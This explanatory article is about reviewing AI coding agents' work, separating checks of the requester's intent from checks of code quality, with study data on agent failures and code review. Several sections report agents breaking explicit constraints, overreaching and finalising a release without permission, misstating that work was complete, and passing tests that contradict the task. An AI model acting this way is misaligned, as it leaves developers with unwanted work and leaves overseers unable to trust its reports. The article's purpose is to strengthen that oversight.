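# Separating intent validation from quality verification when overseeing AI agents

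## What is the difference between checking intent and checking quality?

AI coding agents are programs that take a request in ordinary language, then edit files and run commands to carry it out. The requester, a colleague, or another AI model then has to decide whether to accept the work. That decision depends on whether the work does what the requester wanted and whether it is well made. Software engineers have had separate names for these two questions since at least 1984, but a reviewer often answers both in the same review and gives a single verdict, approve or reject. Whether reviewers catch more errors by separating the questions depends on exactly what they separate, and the terms are harder to define than they seem.

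A developer working on a website of trending memes asked an agent "could we paginate?" Paginating a list usually means dividing it into pages, with controls for moving between them. The agent instead built infinite scroll, where more items load as the reader moves down, and called it pagination. When the developer asked how to get to the next page, the agent replied that there was no need to. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports this exchange in a study of 20,574 real coding sessions. The paper does not report how good the code was, but if it was fast, secure, tidy, and correct in every test, a reviewer who checked only workmanship would approve it. The reviewer would be right by that standard, even though the developer did not get the pages they asked for.

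### From intent to specification to output

The developer's intent is what they want to achieve, whether or not anyone wrote it down. The specification is the written statement of the task, which both the agent and the reviewer work from. It can run to hundreds of pages on a large project, but here it is three words long. The output is what the agent hands over, typically a pull request (a proposed change to a code base) with a diff, the list of lines it changes. Part of what the developer wants can be lost between intent and specification, or between specification and output.

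That chain allows three checks. In the first, a reviewer asks whether the specification, "could we paginate?", expresses the developer's intent. It does so only loosely, because a reader could take "paginate" to include scrolling. A reviewer can't settle this from the text alone without being the developer, asking the developer, or at least knowing what the site is for.

A reviewer can also compare the output with the specification. This check measures specification fidelity, which is how closely the output does what the specification says, no less and no more. The infinite scroll arguably satisfies the developer's three-word request, and the agent argued that it did. If the developer had asked for numbered pages with "next" and "previous" buttons, the same code would obviously have failed. The outcome of this check depends heavily on how precise the specification is, because nearly any output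 can satisfy a vague one.

Checking quality means judging the output against general standards, such as whether the code is free of faults, secure, readable, and easy for the next person to change. A reviewer can judge much of this from the diff without seeing the request, because the same standards apply to a meme site and a payroll system.

Intent validation means checking that the specification and the output serve the intent, and it includes checking the output against the specification. Quality verification means checking that the output is well made. Treating the check against the specification as part of intent validation needs defending, because most engineers would put it under quality verification.

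### Boehm's two questions and the trap in the words

The classic statement of the distinction comes from the software engineer Barry Boehm. In his version, as given in UC Irvine's lecture slides *Requirements Verification and Validation* (2010), verification means asking "Am I building the product right?" and validation means asking "Am I building the right product?" This distinction is enough for everyday purposes. The flawless scroll, for example, passes verification but fails validation.

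The formal definitions, which the slides take from Boehm's 1984 article in *IEEE Software*, are less clear-cut. Verification determines whether the products of one phase of development fulfil the requirements set in the previous phase. Validation evaluates the software at the end of development to ensure that it complies with the software requirements. Taken literally, both compare work with requirements, and they differ mainly in when they happen and how far back the requirements they check against were set. Software that passes validation is therefore the "right product" only if the requirements were right to begin with.

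The main standard on verification and validation is IEEE 1012, maintained by the engineering body IEEE. In the 2004 edition, verification provides evidence on whether software conforms to its requirements, whether it satisfies "standards, practices, and conventions", and whether each stage of work is completed properly before the next begins (IEEE, 2005). Validation provides evidence on whether the software satisfies the system requirements that apply to it, solves the right problem, and satisfies its intended use and its users' needs. The current edition also covers hardware and whole systems, and IEEE (2025) summarises it with the same distinction between conforming to the requirements of an activity and satisfying intended use and user needs.

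In the pagination case, IEEE's verification covers both comparing the infinite scroll with the written request and looking for sloppy code. Only the third check, whether the developer can use the result, is clearly validation. An engineer who hears that a team "split verification from validation" will therefore assume that the comparison with the ticket stayed with the code-quality work, whereas here it is part of checking intent.

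To check intent, a reviewer has to read the request and work out what the user wants, but they can often judge qualities such as security and readability from the code alone. If the worry is that reviewers get absorbed in the code and forget the request, the line between intent and quality has to separate checks that start from the request from those that don't.

Agents also work from much less detailed specifications than Boehm or IEEE had in mind. A conventional requirements document is reviewed before anyone builds from it, and a tester can then compare the software with it more or less clause by clause. Tang and colleagues note that developers who use agents rarely give a complete specification at the outset and refine their requests turn by turn. If the request is only three words long, a reviewer has to guess what the developer meant in order to say whether the output matches the specification,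 so the two checks merge.

There is a cost, which is that anyone moving between this usage and the engineering literature has to translate. But the engineers don't agree among themselves either. IEC 61508, the international standard for safety-related electronic systems, describes software validation as confirming that the software satisfies its safety requirements specification. That is a check of output against specification, under the opposite name. A textbook chapter, *Verification and Validation (V&V)*, quotes this definition and objects to it. Its argument is that there are two tasks, knowing that one has the right specification and knowing that the software fulfils it, and that the standards' vocabulary does not separate them. If "requirements" means the written specification, engineers have no word at all for software that fulfils the specification and fails the need. (Infinite scroll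 for "could we paginate?" is close to being an example.)

Other sources show the same drift. The Department of Energy's glossary entry *Validation* credits IEEE 1012 with two alternative definitions, one of which requires only that a system "satisfies specified requirements". Armstrong's (2011) conference talk *Validation*, subtitled "Losing its Differentiation", describes verification as correspondence between a product and its specification and validation as compliance with "an original requirement", but doesn't explain how an original requirement differs from a specification. *Validation (glossary)* in SEBoK, a reference work for systems engineers, includes the phrase "The right system was built", but it also explains one definition as whether a system meets customers' needs "as stated and agreed". Under that reading, the developer who never mentioned page buttons would have no grounds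 for complaint.

A diagram from INCOSE, the International Council on Systems Engineering, has separate verification and validation questions for the requirements, the design and the finished system. One can validate a requirement before any code exists by asking whether it is the right thing to build, and verify it by asking whether its author has defined it correctly. The word "validation" alone therefore leaves unclear what is being checked and against what, so it is safer to name both.

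### Telling a wrong-problem error from an ordinary fault

The errors of most interest here are wrong-problem errors, which better execution cannot fix. A reviewer can identify one by asking whether the output would still have failed the requester if the agent had carried out its own plan perfectly.

Perfect execution would not have satisfied the developer in the infinite scroll case, because the plan the agent announced before starting already included making the page scrollable. Suppose the agent had instead planned and built numbered pages, but an off-by-one error (a slip in counting where a range starts or ends) made each page after the first skip an item. Perfect execution would then have satisfied the developer, so this is an ordinary fault. Tang and colleagues draw nearly the same distinction in their coding scheme. They use "faulty implementation" when the agent had "the right intent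 and the right scope" but wrote incorrect code, and "misread developer intent" when the agent misunderstood the developer.

The off-by-one error raises a difficulty because it also breaks the specification. Nobody who asks for pages wants items missing from them. A reviewer who checks the output against the request by clicking through the list may well find the gap, and a reviewer of code quality may find it by reading the loop. Tests may miss it. GitHub's *Agent pull requests are everywhere. Here's how to review them* lists off-by-one errors in pagination among its examples of agent code that compiles, passes every test and is still wrong. The type of error therefore doesn't determine which check finds it. If intent reviewers report more errors in an experiment, that doesn't show that they report more wrong-problem errors, because some of the extra errors may be counting mistakes they noticed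 while using the page.

Unrequested extras are harder to classify. Suppose the agent builds the numbered pages but also adds a search box and a new caching layer, all working. The output does more than the specification says, so it fails on fidelity. Engineers treat this as a real defect, and NASA's software engineering handbook includes making sure that "no unintended features are introduced" among the aims of checking requirements. Whether it is also a wrong-problem error depends on whether the developer would reject the result. The developer might welcome the search box but reject the caching layer, however well written, because somebody now has to maintain it.

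Some cases are both an excess and a misreading. In one session that Tang and colleagues describe, a developer asked why a slide was showing in landscape. The agent took the question for a complaint and changed the format, but the developer wanted the whole presentation in landscape. The researchers also labeled 39% of the overreach episodes as misread intent. An agent can also understand the goal and still solve the wrong problem by breaking an explicit constraint. Another developer wanted a minimal database change to allow empty values in one column, and the agent expanded it into a full migration workflow. If the agent planned the larger job, its plan already broke the constraint, and even flawless execution would have delivered something the developer had ruled out.

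Some requirements are never stated. The developer who asked for pagination did not add that page two must not show other people's private memes. O'Reilly's *AI Code Review Only Catches Half of Your Bugs*, a 2026 article on AI-written code, describes a web service that has clean code, sanitised inputs and a safe database query but lets any logged-in user delete any other user's data, because nobody wrote down that only administrators may delete. The article calls this a missing requirement rather than a coding error. But almost any definition of quality, including the one above, covers security, so the flaw could count as a failure of either intent or quality.

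It makes sense to divide security requirements by what the reviewer needs to know. Protection against hostile input is a general standard that a reviewer can demand of any web service without knowing what the service is for, but who may delete whose data depends on the organisation, so the reviewer has to find that out. The earlier test for a wrong-problem error still applies. An agent that never planned a permission check has made a wrong-problem error, because executing its plan perfectly would still leave the data unprotected, while an agent that planned the check but wrote it badly has made an ordinary fault. The O'Reilly article also says that about half of all security defects are violations of intent. That figure deserves some caution because it comes from a 2006 estimate by the security author Gary McGraw that defects divide about evenly between implementation bugs and design flaws,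 and a design flaw can also be poor engineering toward a goal that everyone understood.

The test depends on the agent's plan, which may not be visible. In the same article's opening example, the author had an agent build a small app to say when to leave home for the bus. The app accurately predicted the wait for a bus going the opposite way, because the agent had selected the wrong stop's identifier. This is a wrong-problem error if the agent planned to show the next bus at that stop, but a slip in execution if it meant the right direction and looked up the wrong number. The finished app would be the same in both cases. The article's remedy is a one-sentence requirement naming the direction. This suggests that the agent had to guess, which favours the first explanation but doesn't prove it. Conversation logs often leave this kind of doubt. Tang and colleagues could not determine a cause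 for about 27% of the episodes in their study.

The doubt matters little to a reviewer, because the app needs fixing either way. It does matter to anyone counting errors, or deciding whether to improve the code checks or ask the requester a quick question.

The test also does not show who is at fault. If a specification misstates the intent, an agent that follows it exactly will produce a wrong-problem error even though the agent made no mistake.

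### How separate is "separate"?

In a combined review, one reviewer judges intent and quality together, in one pass, and gives one verdict. A split review separates the two judgments. There are at least five ways to separate them, and they differ a good deal in what they change.

- Separate verdicts in one pass. The reviewer reads the pagination change once and fills in two boxes, one for whether it matches the request and one for whether it is well made. Only the form of the answer changes. If the polish of the code has already coloured the reviewer's view of everything else (psychologists call this the halo effect), the two boxes may record one impression twice.
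- Separate passes by one reviewer. The reviewer first reads the request and tries the page, gives a verdict, and only then opens the code. Each question gets its own stretch of attention. A reviewer who thinks that infinite scroll is pagination will still think so on both passes.
- Separate reviewers. One person, or one AI model, takes the request and another takes the code. A second reader may doubt what the first took for granted, but if both have only the same three words in front of them, they can both misread them in the same way.
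- Reviewers with different information. The intent reviewer sees the whole conversation and the running page, perhaps talks to the developer, and never sees the code; the quality reviewer sees the diff and the tests. This changes what each of them is able to know, and it keeps the elegance of the code away from the person who judges its purpose.
- Separate organisations. Independent verification and validation, or IV&V, is the engineering practice of giving the checking to an outside body. IEEE requires that body to be technically, managerially and financially independent of the developer, and NASA uses the same definition.

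The last of these, IV&V, differs from the rest because it separates the people who build from the people who check. The checkers do both verification and validation, and the definition allows one person to do the two together. IEEE's standard doesn't separate the activities either. It calls them "interrelated and complementary", has each use the other's results, and doesn't specify which organisation performs them. An IV&V team may catch a wrong-problem error because of its independence from the developer, its budget, or its methods, and separating intent from quality may have played no part.

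Evidence about one degree of separation is therefore not evidence about another. If an experiment found that two boxes on a form catch no more errors than one, that would be weak evidence about a second reviewer who has spoken to the developer, because the form gave nobody any new knowledge. A strong record for outside organisations in spaceflight would not show that a second prompt to the same AI model is worth running. Increasing the degree of separation also changes other things, most obviously effort. Two reviewers spend more time on a change than one, and might find more errors even if each checked both intent and quality. A fair trial of separate reviewers has to compare them with two people who each check both.

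## How often do AI agents solve the wrong problem?

A separate check on intent is worth debating only if agents sometimes solve the wrong problem. Published figures on how common these errors are differ by more than a factor of ten. Tang and colleagues, whose study supplied the pagination case, found misread intent in 27% of the episodes where developers objected to an agent's work. A study of rejected pull requests reported 2% for the nearest equivalent. Neither figure is a rate of wrong-problem errors per task, and most of the gap comes from differences in what the researchers could observe.

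### What developers object to

Tang and colleagues took 14,789 sessions from public repositories whose developers use SpecStory, a tool that exports chats with coding agents. They added 5,785 sessions from SWE-chat, a dataset of command-line sessions from developers who agreed to public logging. About three-fifths of the combined sessions took place in a code editor, and the rest at the command line.

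The researchers counted an episode only if the developer corrected the agent or pushed back in the chat. They had a language model, GPT-5.4, read each session in full, because a complaint in turn eight may make sense only in light of an instruction in turn three. The model wrote a short record of each episode, with quotations from the conversation.

This first pass produced 29,896 records, which was far too many. When the researchers read 100 of them, they found two recurring mistakes. The model flagged behaviour that hadn't bothered the developer, and it marked as failures things the log couldn't show, such as skipping a step that the agent may have carried out off the record. A second pass by the same model removed nearly half, leaving 16,118 episodes. Two experts checked 200 of these and judged 93% genuine. Annotators also reread 30 sessions to look for missed episodes and rated the extraction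 1.77 out of 2 on average, so it seems to have caught most of the visible complaints.

GPT-5.4 then sorted the episodes into seven categories.

| Category | What the agent did | Share of episodes |
|---|---|---|
| Violated constraint | Broke an explicit instruction or limit | 38.33% |
| Misread intent | Acted on a wrong reading of the request | 26.95% |
| Inaccurate self-report | Misstated the status of its own work | 22.58% |
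| Faulty implementation | Attempted the right task but wrote incorrect code | 17.82% |
| Wrong diagnosis | Misunderstood the code base or the technical fault | 11.56% |
| Overreach | Went beyond what the developer had asked for | 10.20% |
| Operational error | Issued a malformed command or tool call | 2.87% |

The shares add up to about 130% because three episodes in ten carry more than one label, so misread intent and violated constraints can't be added together to conclude that 65% of complaints concern the wrong problem. The constraint category also includes other kinds of errors. Some agents kept asking for confirmation after the developer had told them to stop, which is irritating but doesn't affect the output. Others broke a limit on the work itself, like the agent that turned a minimal database change into a full migration, and those are wrong-problem errors. Misread intent is the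 closest single category to solving the wrong problem, though not an exact match. The labels are also somewhat noisy, as the model's categories matched the experts' 84% of the time on a sample of 100 episodes.

Inaccurate self-reports are a different kind of failure, but they also matter to reviewers. One developer asked an agent to recheck a task item by item and confirm that the feature worked. The agent reported that all ten items were complete, but when the developer tried to add an extra IP address, they got an error because the database had no column for it. In 28% of episodes with inaccurate self-reports, the agent had also violated a constraint, typically by claiming to have met a condition when it hadn't. A reviewer who relies on the agent's summary to learn what a change does would miss these failures.

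### Causes, trends and corrections

Tang and colleagues traced 44% of misread-intent episodes to a request that was ambiguous or left out something important, which was the most common cause. In 74% of episodes with violated constraints, the agent had clearly received the instruction but failed to follow it. Comparing the output with the written request can therefore expose most violated constraints, but it will miss many misreadings. The cause labels are less reliable than the rest of the study, however. The two experts agreed on only 65% of them, and the model matched their agreed answer on 72%.

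Between February 2025 and April 2026, the number of complaint episodes per developer message fell. Among those complaints, the shares involving faulty implementation, wrong diagnosis and overreach also fell, while the shares involving violated constraints and inaccurate self-reports grew. This doesn't mean that agents broke more constraints than before, because complaints became rarer overall. The share involving misread intent showed no significant trend in either editor or command-line sessions. Tang and colleagues suggest that training rewards code that runs and passes tests, while obedience to a developer's limits is harder to measure and so harder to reward. That explanation is plausible, but the mix of agents and users changed over the same months, and the data end before the current generation of models.

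Most episodes wasted the developer's time and reduced their trust but did not damage the system. Eleven caused damage that was hard to reverse, including one in which the agent finalised a release without permission. Only 9% of the episodes had a visible resolution in the log. Of those, 91% ended with the agent fixing the problem after the developer complained, 6% with the developer taking over, and 3% with the agent correcting itself. The last figure is low partly because the count relied on developer complaints, so it missed mistakes that agents fixed before anyone objected.

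The same rule excludes errors that nobody noticed and errors that developers silently fixed. The researchers expect developers to be most likely to do this with small coding faults, since fixing a line by hand can be quicker than complaining about it. If so, misread intent makes up a smaller share of all errors than it appears to.

### What maintainers reject

Pull requests provide evidence from a later stage of the work, when someone, usually the project's maintainer, decides whether to merge the change into the shared code.

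*On the Use of Agentic Coding* (Watanabe, Li and colleagues, 2025) examined 567 pull requests that developers had made with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, in 157 open-source projects. Maintainers merged 83.8% of them, compared with 91.0% of similar requests written by people. The study attributed 2.2% of the 92 rejected Claude Code requests to "strategic misalignment", meaning a mistake in what to build rather than how to build it.

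That 2.2% is two pull requests out of 92. One contained technically correct changes that did not touch the performance bottlenecks the maintainers cared about. The other proposed a large-scale change that brought too little benefit under the project's own policy. Because the count is so small, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from under 1% to nearly 8%. The maintainers also gave no reason in 59 of the 92 cases, and among the 33 with a recorded reason, the share is 6%. Only four requests were turned down for technical shortcomings, so two of the six objections to the substance of a change were about its purpose. Six cases are too few for a firm conclusion, but nothing in them suggests that wrong-problem errors are negligible compared with bad code.

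A larger study, *Where Do AI Coding Agents Fail?* (Ehsani, Al Mujahid and colleagues, January 2026), sampled 600 rejected pull requests from more than 33,000 submitted by five agents and labeled them by hand. The researchers could still open 562 of them. Of these, 228 had closed without any meaningful human attention, 142 duplicated other work, and 99 failed the project's automated builds or tests.

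Wrong-problem errors could be in several of the smaller categories. The label "incorrect implementation", with 19 requests, covers work that is technically wrong or "solves the wrong problem despite a correct task description", so it combines the two kinds of error that need separating here. Another 24 requests added unwanted features, in 9 the agent misunderstood or ignored a reviewer's instructions, and in 7 the description showed a misunderstanding of the task. If all 59 were wrong-problem errors, they would make up 10% of the 562 requests, or 18% of those that someone reviewed. The real number is surely lower, since one of the quoted objections to an unwanted feature was that the change was too big to review.

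Other studies also found many rejections with no clear explanation. *Why Agentic-PRs Get Rejected* (2026) reports that 67.9% of rejected requests had no clear feedback. Peralta, Hoshi and colleagues (2026), in *Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?*, read 353 rejected requests and found a clear failure by the agent in 35.7%, a workflow reason such as a duplicate or inactivity in 31.2%, and no visible reason in the remaining 33.1%. They counted a clear failure only when tests failed or someone commented that the change did not work, so a working change that nobody wanted would not have qualified.

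Category names can also mislead. *Understanding the Rejection of Fixes Generated by Agentic Pull Requests* (2026) lists "wrong approach" among 14 reasons for rejecting bug fixes. The label refers to requests that were closed because somebody had resolved the issue with a different implementation, though it sounds as if the agent solved the wrong problem. The same label can also account for very different shares of rejections in different samples. "Do not add value" accounts for one of the 92 rejections that Watanabe and colleagues read, but for 8.7% of the rejected security-related requests by GitHub's Copilot in *Insights into Security-Related AI-Generated Pull Requests* (2026).

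### Why the rates differ so much

The two percentages differ partly because they have different denominators. Misread intent is 27% of complaints made during the work, while strategic misalignment is 2% of rejections at the end. Neither denominator includes work that nobody objected to. The 27% comes to about 4,340 episodes in 20,574 sessions, or roughly 21 per 100 sessions, which is closer to a rate, though some sessions contain several episodes and many contain none.

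Definitions affect the reported rate even when the data are nearly the same. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026), which describes a later and larger release of the dataset Tang and colleagues used, reports that users pushed back after about 46% of their prompts. For command-line sessions, Tang and colleagues report about one episode per 20 developer messages. The figures don't contradict each other, because one episode can span several messages and Tang and colleagues' filter discarded anything it couldn't tie to firm evidence. But quoting either one alone would give a very different impression of how agents behave.

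What people write down also differs. A developer in a chat has to say what is wrong to get it fixed, while a maintainer can close the pull request without giving a reason, and often does.

The largest difference is probably that contributors filter the agent's work before maintainers see it. The developer who got infinite scroll complained within one turn, long before there was a pull request to reject. Contributors know what they asked for, so those who read the agent's work before submitting it will catch many of its misunderstandings. Maintainers usually don't know what the contributor asked for, and they judge whether a change suits the project. The large-scale change that broke project policy may have been exactly what its contributor wanted. Rejection statistics therefore miss many failures to do what the requester asked, and include some changes that did what was asked.

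### Work that passes its tests

Automated tests are another filter, and many teams and benchmarks rely on them to decide whether an agent has finished. SWE-bench Verified, a widely used set of 500 real issues from open-source projects, counts an issue as resolved if the project's tests pass.

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, tested this standard with the people who decide whether to accept the code. For its *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), four maintainers from three of the benchmark's projects reviewed 296 patches by five AI models without knowing whether a person or a model had written them. They also reviewed 47 human patches that the projects had already merged, and accepted only 68%. METR treated 68% as a perfect score, so a model with a 34% acceptance rate would score 50%. Even with this adjustment, the maintainers would have rejected roughly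 half of the AI patches that passed the tests. On average, the models scored 24 percentage points lower with maintainers than with the automated grader.

The result shows that maintainers objected to many patches that passed the tests, but not that half of the passing patches solved the wrong problem. Maintainers could reject a patch for poor code quality, damage to other code, or a failure of "core functionality", which METR defined as not correctly resolving the issue or having bugs. That last reason again combines wrong-problem errors with ordinary bugs. The models had one attempt each with no feedback, and the newest was Claude Sonnet 4.5, which is now more than a year old.

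Tests are sometimes too weak to catch incorrect patches. *Rebuild Dossier* (2026) reports that UTBoost, a tool that generates additional tests, exposed 345 patches that two versions of SWE-bench had wrongly counted as passing. Tests can also be too strict. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise* notes that developers write the tests in a pull request to check one particular change, so an equally valid solution may fail them. A failed test therefore doesn't prove that the agent solved the wrong problem.

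*ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) measures how often agents pass tests that contradict the written task. It alters the tests of existing benchmarks so that, for example, a function that should return 2 for a certain input must return 3 to pass. The instructions told agents to put the written task first, so any agent that passed had departed from the specification. With a single expected value changed in SWE-bench tasks, GPT-5 passed 76% of the time. With the correct test kept and a contradictory one added beside it, GPT-5 passed 54% of the time, Claude Opus 4.1 passed 50%, and the average over all the models tested was 38%. On short programming puzzles with one altered value, GPT-5 passed only 2.9% of the time.

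These are fairly pure wrong-problem errors, because an agent that aims to pass the test will fail the requester however well it codes. But Zhong and colleagues put a contradiction into every task, so their rates don't show how often tests and requests conflict in ordinary work. They also tested models from 2025.

More recently, *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (Cuadron and Gupta, 2026) tested ten agents, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, on chains of 20 coding requests, each building on the code left by the last. The agents never saw the tests that graded them and submitted each piece of work when they believed it was finished. Each request had a specification of about 600 words, which gave the agents far more detail than "could we paginate?"

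Agents submitted work that failed the request's hidden tests in about 6.5% of 55,545 graded requests. Including cases where they broke something that had worked before, there were 4,787 failures. An AI judge attributed 14% of these failures to a requirement the agent had not implemented, and this rose to 18% after a second model re-ran the doubtful cases. Agents therefore declared the work finished with part of the specification missing in between one and two of every hundred requests.

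This is the closest these studies come to a rate that doesn't depend on somebody complaining, but it is still rough. In an earlier round of labeling, two AI judges chose the same cause only 55% of the time, and some missing requirements will be slips by an agent that had planned to include them. Cuadron and Gupta also say that they measured fixed tests, not user intent. A model wrote the specifications from the tests, which removes most of the ambiguity that causes misread intent in real sessions. The rate of wrong-problem errors is probably a good deal higher for requests as vague as the ones developers type into a chat.

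### How many go unnoticed?

The session data contain only the errors that developers caught, so they don't show how many wrong-problem errors get past existing checks, which is the most important number for assessing a second review. If developers notice nine in ten cases of misread intent, the roughly 4,340 recorded episodes imply about 480 more that were missed. If they notice only half, about another 4,340 were missed. The logs don't favour either assumption, and the choice greatly affects any calculation of whether a separate intent review is worthwhile.

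Some types of error are probably much easier to detect than others. Anyone who opens the memes page will see that it has no page buttons, but a missing rule about who may delete whose data shows up only if somebody thinks to try deleting someone else's. Baumann and colleagues observe that users typically catch errors only when they inspect the output, and that Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification in only about 3% of turns. Agents don't reliably admit failure either. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) reports that on AppWorld, a set of tasks in simulated personal apps, agents that announce when they are done claimed success in 75.8% of the tasks they failed.

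Some signs suggest that people are checking less, but they are ambiguous. Baumann and colleagues found that the share of sessions in which an agent wrote practically all of the committed code rose from under 20% to over 50% in eight months. Users kept 65% of the agent's lines in those sessions, compared with 56% in sessions where they and the agent shared the writing. The agents may have understood the users better, or the users may have looked less closely, and the researchers say they can't tell which. Peralta and colleagues read 364 merged pull requests and found no visible round of feedback or correction in 79% of them. That fits careful reviewers who found nothing to fix as well as it fits reviewers who barely looked.

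Measuring how often agents solve the wrong problem would require taking a random sample of accepted work back to the people who requested it and asking whether it was what they wanted. METR came closest by having maintainers re-examine patches that had passed their tests, but the maintainers hadn't made the requests. An AI model could do this more cheaply if it can tell when work departs from a request, which is in doubt. The existing studies support only a loose conclusion. Developers complain about misread requests roughly once in every five sessions, and the number of misreadings that nobody complains about could be a small fraction of that or just as large.

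## What do reviewers notice when they check everything at once?

Most code review is combined review, in which a colleague reads the diff, comments on whatever looks wrong, and then approves the change or asks for more work. Usually nobody tells the reviewer how to divide their time between what the change is for and how well it is written. Researchers have classified the results of such reviews several times for human-written code, and most of the issues reviewers raise concern how easy the code will be to maintain.

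### What ordinary review turns up

In *What Types of Defects Are Really Discovered in Code Reviews?*, Mäntylä and Lassenius (2009) classified the findings of nine reviews at a company that makes engineering software and 23 reviews by groups of students. They separated functional defects, which can make a program fail when it runs, from "evolvability" defects, which make code harder to understand or change, such as uninformative variable names and duplicated code. After they removed false positives, evolvability defects made up 77% of the company's findings and 85% of the students'. An older study by Siy and Votta, whose result they wanted to check, had reported 60% evolvability defects, 18% functional defects and 22% false positives. Without the false positives, its share of evolvability defects is also 77%.

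Part of this imbalance comes from testing before the review. The company's developers and the students had all tested their code, so some functional faults were already gone. Mäntylä and Lassenius compared eight data sets and found that evolvability defects made up more than half of the defects in seven of them. The share varied a lot, and they list earlier testing among the likely reasons. Coding agents also usually run tests before they hand over their work, so a similar imbalance in reviews of their code wouldn't be surprising.

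Reviewers can make comments that nobody acts on, so Beller, Bacchelli and colleagues (2014), in *Modern Code Reviews in Open-Source Projects*, looked at how code changed between submission and acceptance. They considered more than 30 open-source projects that claimed to review their code, found only two that reviewed every change, and classified over 1,400 alterations by hand. Between 69% and 81% of the alterations concerned maintainability, depending on the sample. Edits to code comments alone made up about 20%, and renaming another 10%. Because the study compared submitted code with accepted code, it probably missed any changes that reviewers rejected outright for solving the wrong problem.

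Neither study has a category for wrong-problem errors. The closest is Mäntylä and Lassenius's "larger defects", which covers missing or wrong functionality where the fault can't be traced to a few lines. The company's reviewers found some of these, including a feature that would not have worked in every scenario, but the students found none. Mäntylä and Lassenius also left out earlier schemes' categories for requirements defects, reasoning that those are not defects in the code. Beller and colleagues used nearly the same scheme. If a reviewer had objected that the developer wanted pages and got infinite scroll, the researchers would have had to put the objection in another category.

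*Expectations, Outcomes, and Challenges Of Modern Code Review* (Bacchelli and Bird, 2013) compared what reviewers at Microsoft hoped to find with what they found. Of 873 programmers surveyed, 44% said their main reason for reviewing code was to find defects, and 39% said it was to improve the code. In a sample of 570 comments from real reviews, 29% were about improvements to things like readability and 14% were about defects. Of the 78 comments about defects, 65 concerned slips in logic, such as a wrong condition, and only 6, about 1% of all the comments, concerned high-level issues. Managers had said they wanted reviews to catch design errors as well as small mistakes.

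Some of the people Bacchelli and Bird interviewed blamed reviewers for looking for whatever is easy to find. One senior developer had seen colleagues comment on formatting while they missed security problems. Bacchelli and Bird put more weight on how hard it is to understand a change, and one interviewee said the most difficult thing was "understanding the reason of the change". Questions and answers about what a change was for, or how it worked, were the second most common type of comment. The 1% figure is therefore less damning than it looks, because a reviewer who asks "why does this scroll?" may be about to uncover a wrong-problem error, but the comment would count as a request for understanding, not a defect.

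A more basic limit of all three studies is that they describe what reviewers caught, not what they missed. Colleagues on the same team may rarely build the wrong thing, in which case six high-level comments could be most of what there was to find. To measure misses, researchers have to plant errors and see which reviewers notice them.

### Where attention runs out

Review tools usually list changed files in alphabetical order, and many reviewers start at the top. In slides on reviewer behaviour, Bacchelli (2022) cites an earlier study in which reviewers began with the first file shown in more than half of reviews.

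*First Come First Served* (Fregnan, Braz and colleagues, 2022) examined 219,476 pull requests from 138 Java projects and found that files further down the list received fewer comments. This held after controlling for the number of changed lines, the number of people commenting, and whether the file was a test. Later files might have received fewer comments because they had fewer faults, so the researchers also ran an experiment in which they knew where the faults were.

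Researchers asked 106 people, most of them working developers, to review a change to five short files. The change had two unrelated defects, one in the first file and one in the last, and the researchers swapped these two files for about half of the participants. One defect was in a function that calculates discounts. According to its documentation, customers at membership levels 2 to 4 got 10% off, but the code gave the discount only to levels 3 and 4. When the file with this defect came first, 34 of 56 participants (61%) found the defect, compared with 18 of 50 (36%) when the file came last.

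The second defect was a missing "break" statement, a common slip in Java that makes the program continue into the next case. Here it produced the wrong shipping cost. Participants found it 52% of the time in the first file and 43% of the time in the last, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

Fregnan and colleagues summarise the discount result as 64% lower odds of finding the error. Odds are the number of people who found it divided by the number who didn't. Reviewers were about 41% less likely to find the error, rather than the 64% given in at least one later paper.

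For intent validation, the discount error is more interesting than the missing "break". An experienced reviewer can recognise the missing "break" from the code alone, but the discount code looks fine until somebody compares it with the documentation, which acts as a very small specification. One participant who missed the discount error said they hadn't read the documentation carefully and that "there was not anything obviously wrong with the code". The error is an ordinary fault, since a programmer who carried out the plan properly would have included level 2. But to find it, a reviewer has to compare the code with what somebody asked for, just as they would to find a wrong-problem error.

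Fregnan and colleagues suggest that this comparison takes more mental effort and so suffers more as attention fades. They may well be right, but the experiment can't establish this because it included only one defect of each kind, and the missing "break" also became somewhat harder to find when it came last. The participants' own accounts did little to explain the result, since nearly three quarters said that position had not affected whether they found the discount error.

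Two 2026 papers from the same team report different studies of file order. *Breaking the Alphabet* (Rahman, Codabux and Roy, 2026) reports a survey of 1,355 developers. Only 10.2% thought alphabetical order was the best choice, and 63.9% were concerned that it might make them miss bugs. These are opinions, and the answers in the earlier experiment suggest that developers are not good judges of how a file's position affects them.

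For *Does Order Matter?* (Rahman, Codabux and Roy, September 2026), the team searched the history of 182 projects for signs of bugs that had escaped review. They counted a file as having an escaped bug if the next pull request to touch it included a bug fix to that file. The share of files with an escaped bug rose from 56.7% in first position to 61.5% in thirtieth. This effect is tiny (a correlation of 0.022, where 1 would be a perfect relationship), though with 756,814 file records almost any difference is statistically significant. The measure is also crude, since the team identified bug fixes by words such as "fix" and "error" in the developers' notes and ended up counting well over half of all files as having an escaped bug. The large study doesn't contradict the experiment, but it gives little reason to think that file order matters much for bugs in practice.

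Its results on comments are more useful. Each additional file in a pull request reduced the odds that any given file received a comment by about 8.7%. Files that received more comments were no less likely to need a bug fix later. Many comments on a pull request are therefore weak evidence that reviewers have found its problems.

Besides position and size, working memory can limit what reviewers notice. In *Associating Working Memory Capacity and Code Change Ordering with Code Review Performance* (2019), Baum, Schneider and Bacchelli measured the working memory of 50 participants, meaning how much information they could hold in mind while working, then had them review code with planted defects. People with more working memory were moderately better at finding "delocalized" defects, which reviewers can see only by combining code from several places. For other defects, working memory made almost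 no difference. Reviewers also did better on small changes. It remained unclear whether the order of the code affected efficiency.

Wrong-problem errors are often scattered like this. In the pagination case, the request was in a chat, while the code that loads the memes and the code that displays them could easily be in different files. A reviewer has to remember the request while working out what the files do together. This probably strains working memory in the same way, but Baum and colleagues studied defects spread across code and didn't ask anyone to compare code with a request.

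### Three explanations from psychology

If reviewers do neglect intent when they check everything together, fatigue is one possible reason. Psychologists have described three others, and each would lead reviewers to miss different errors.

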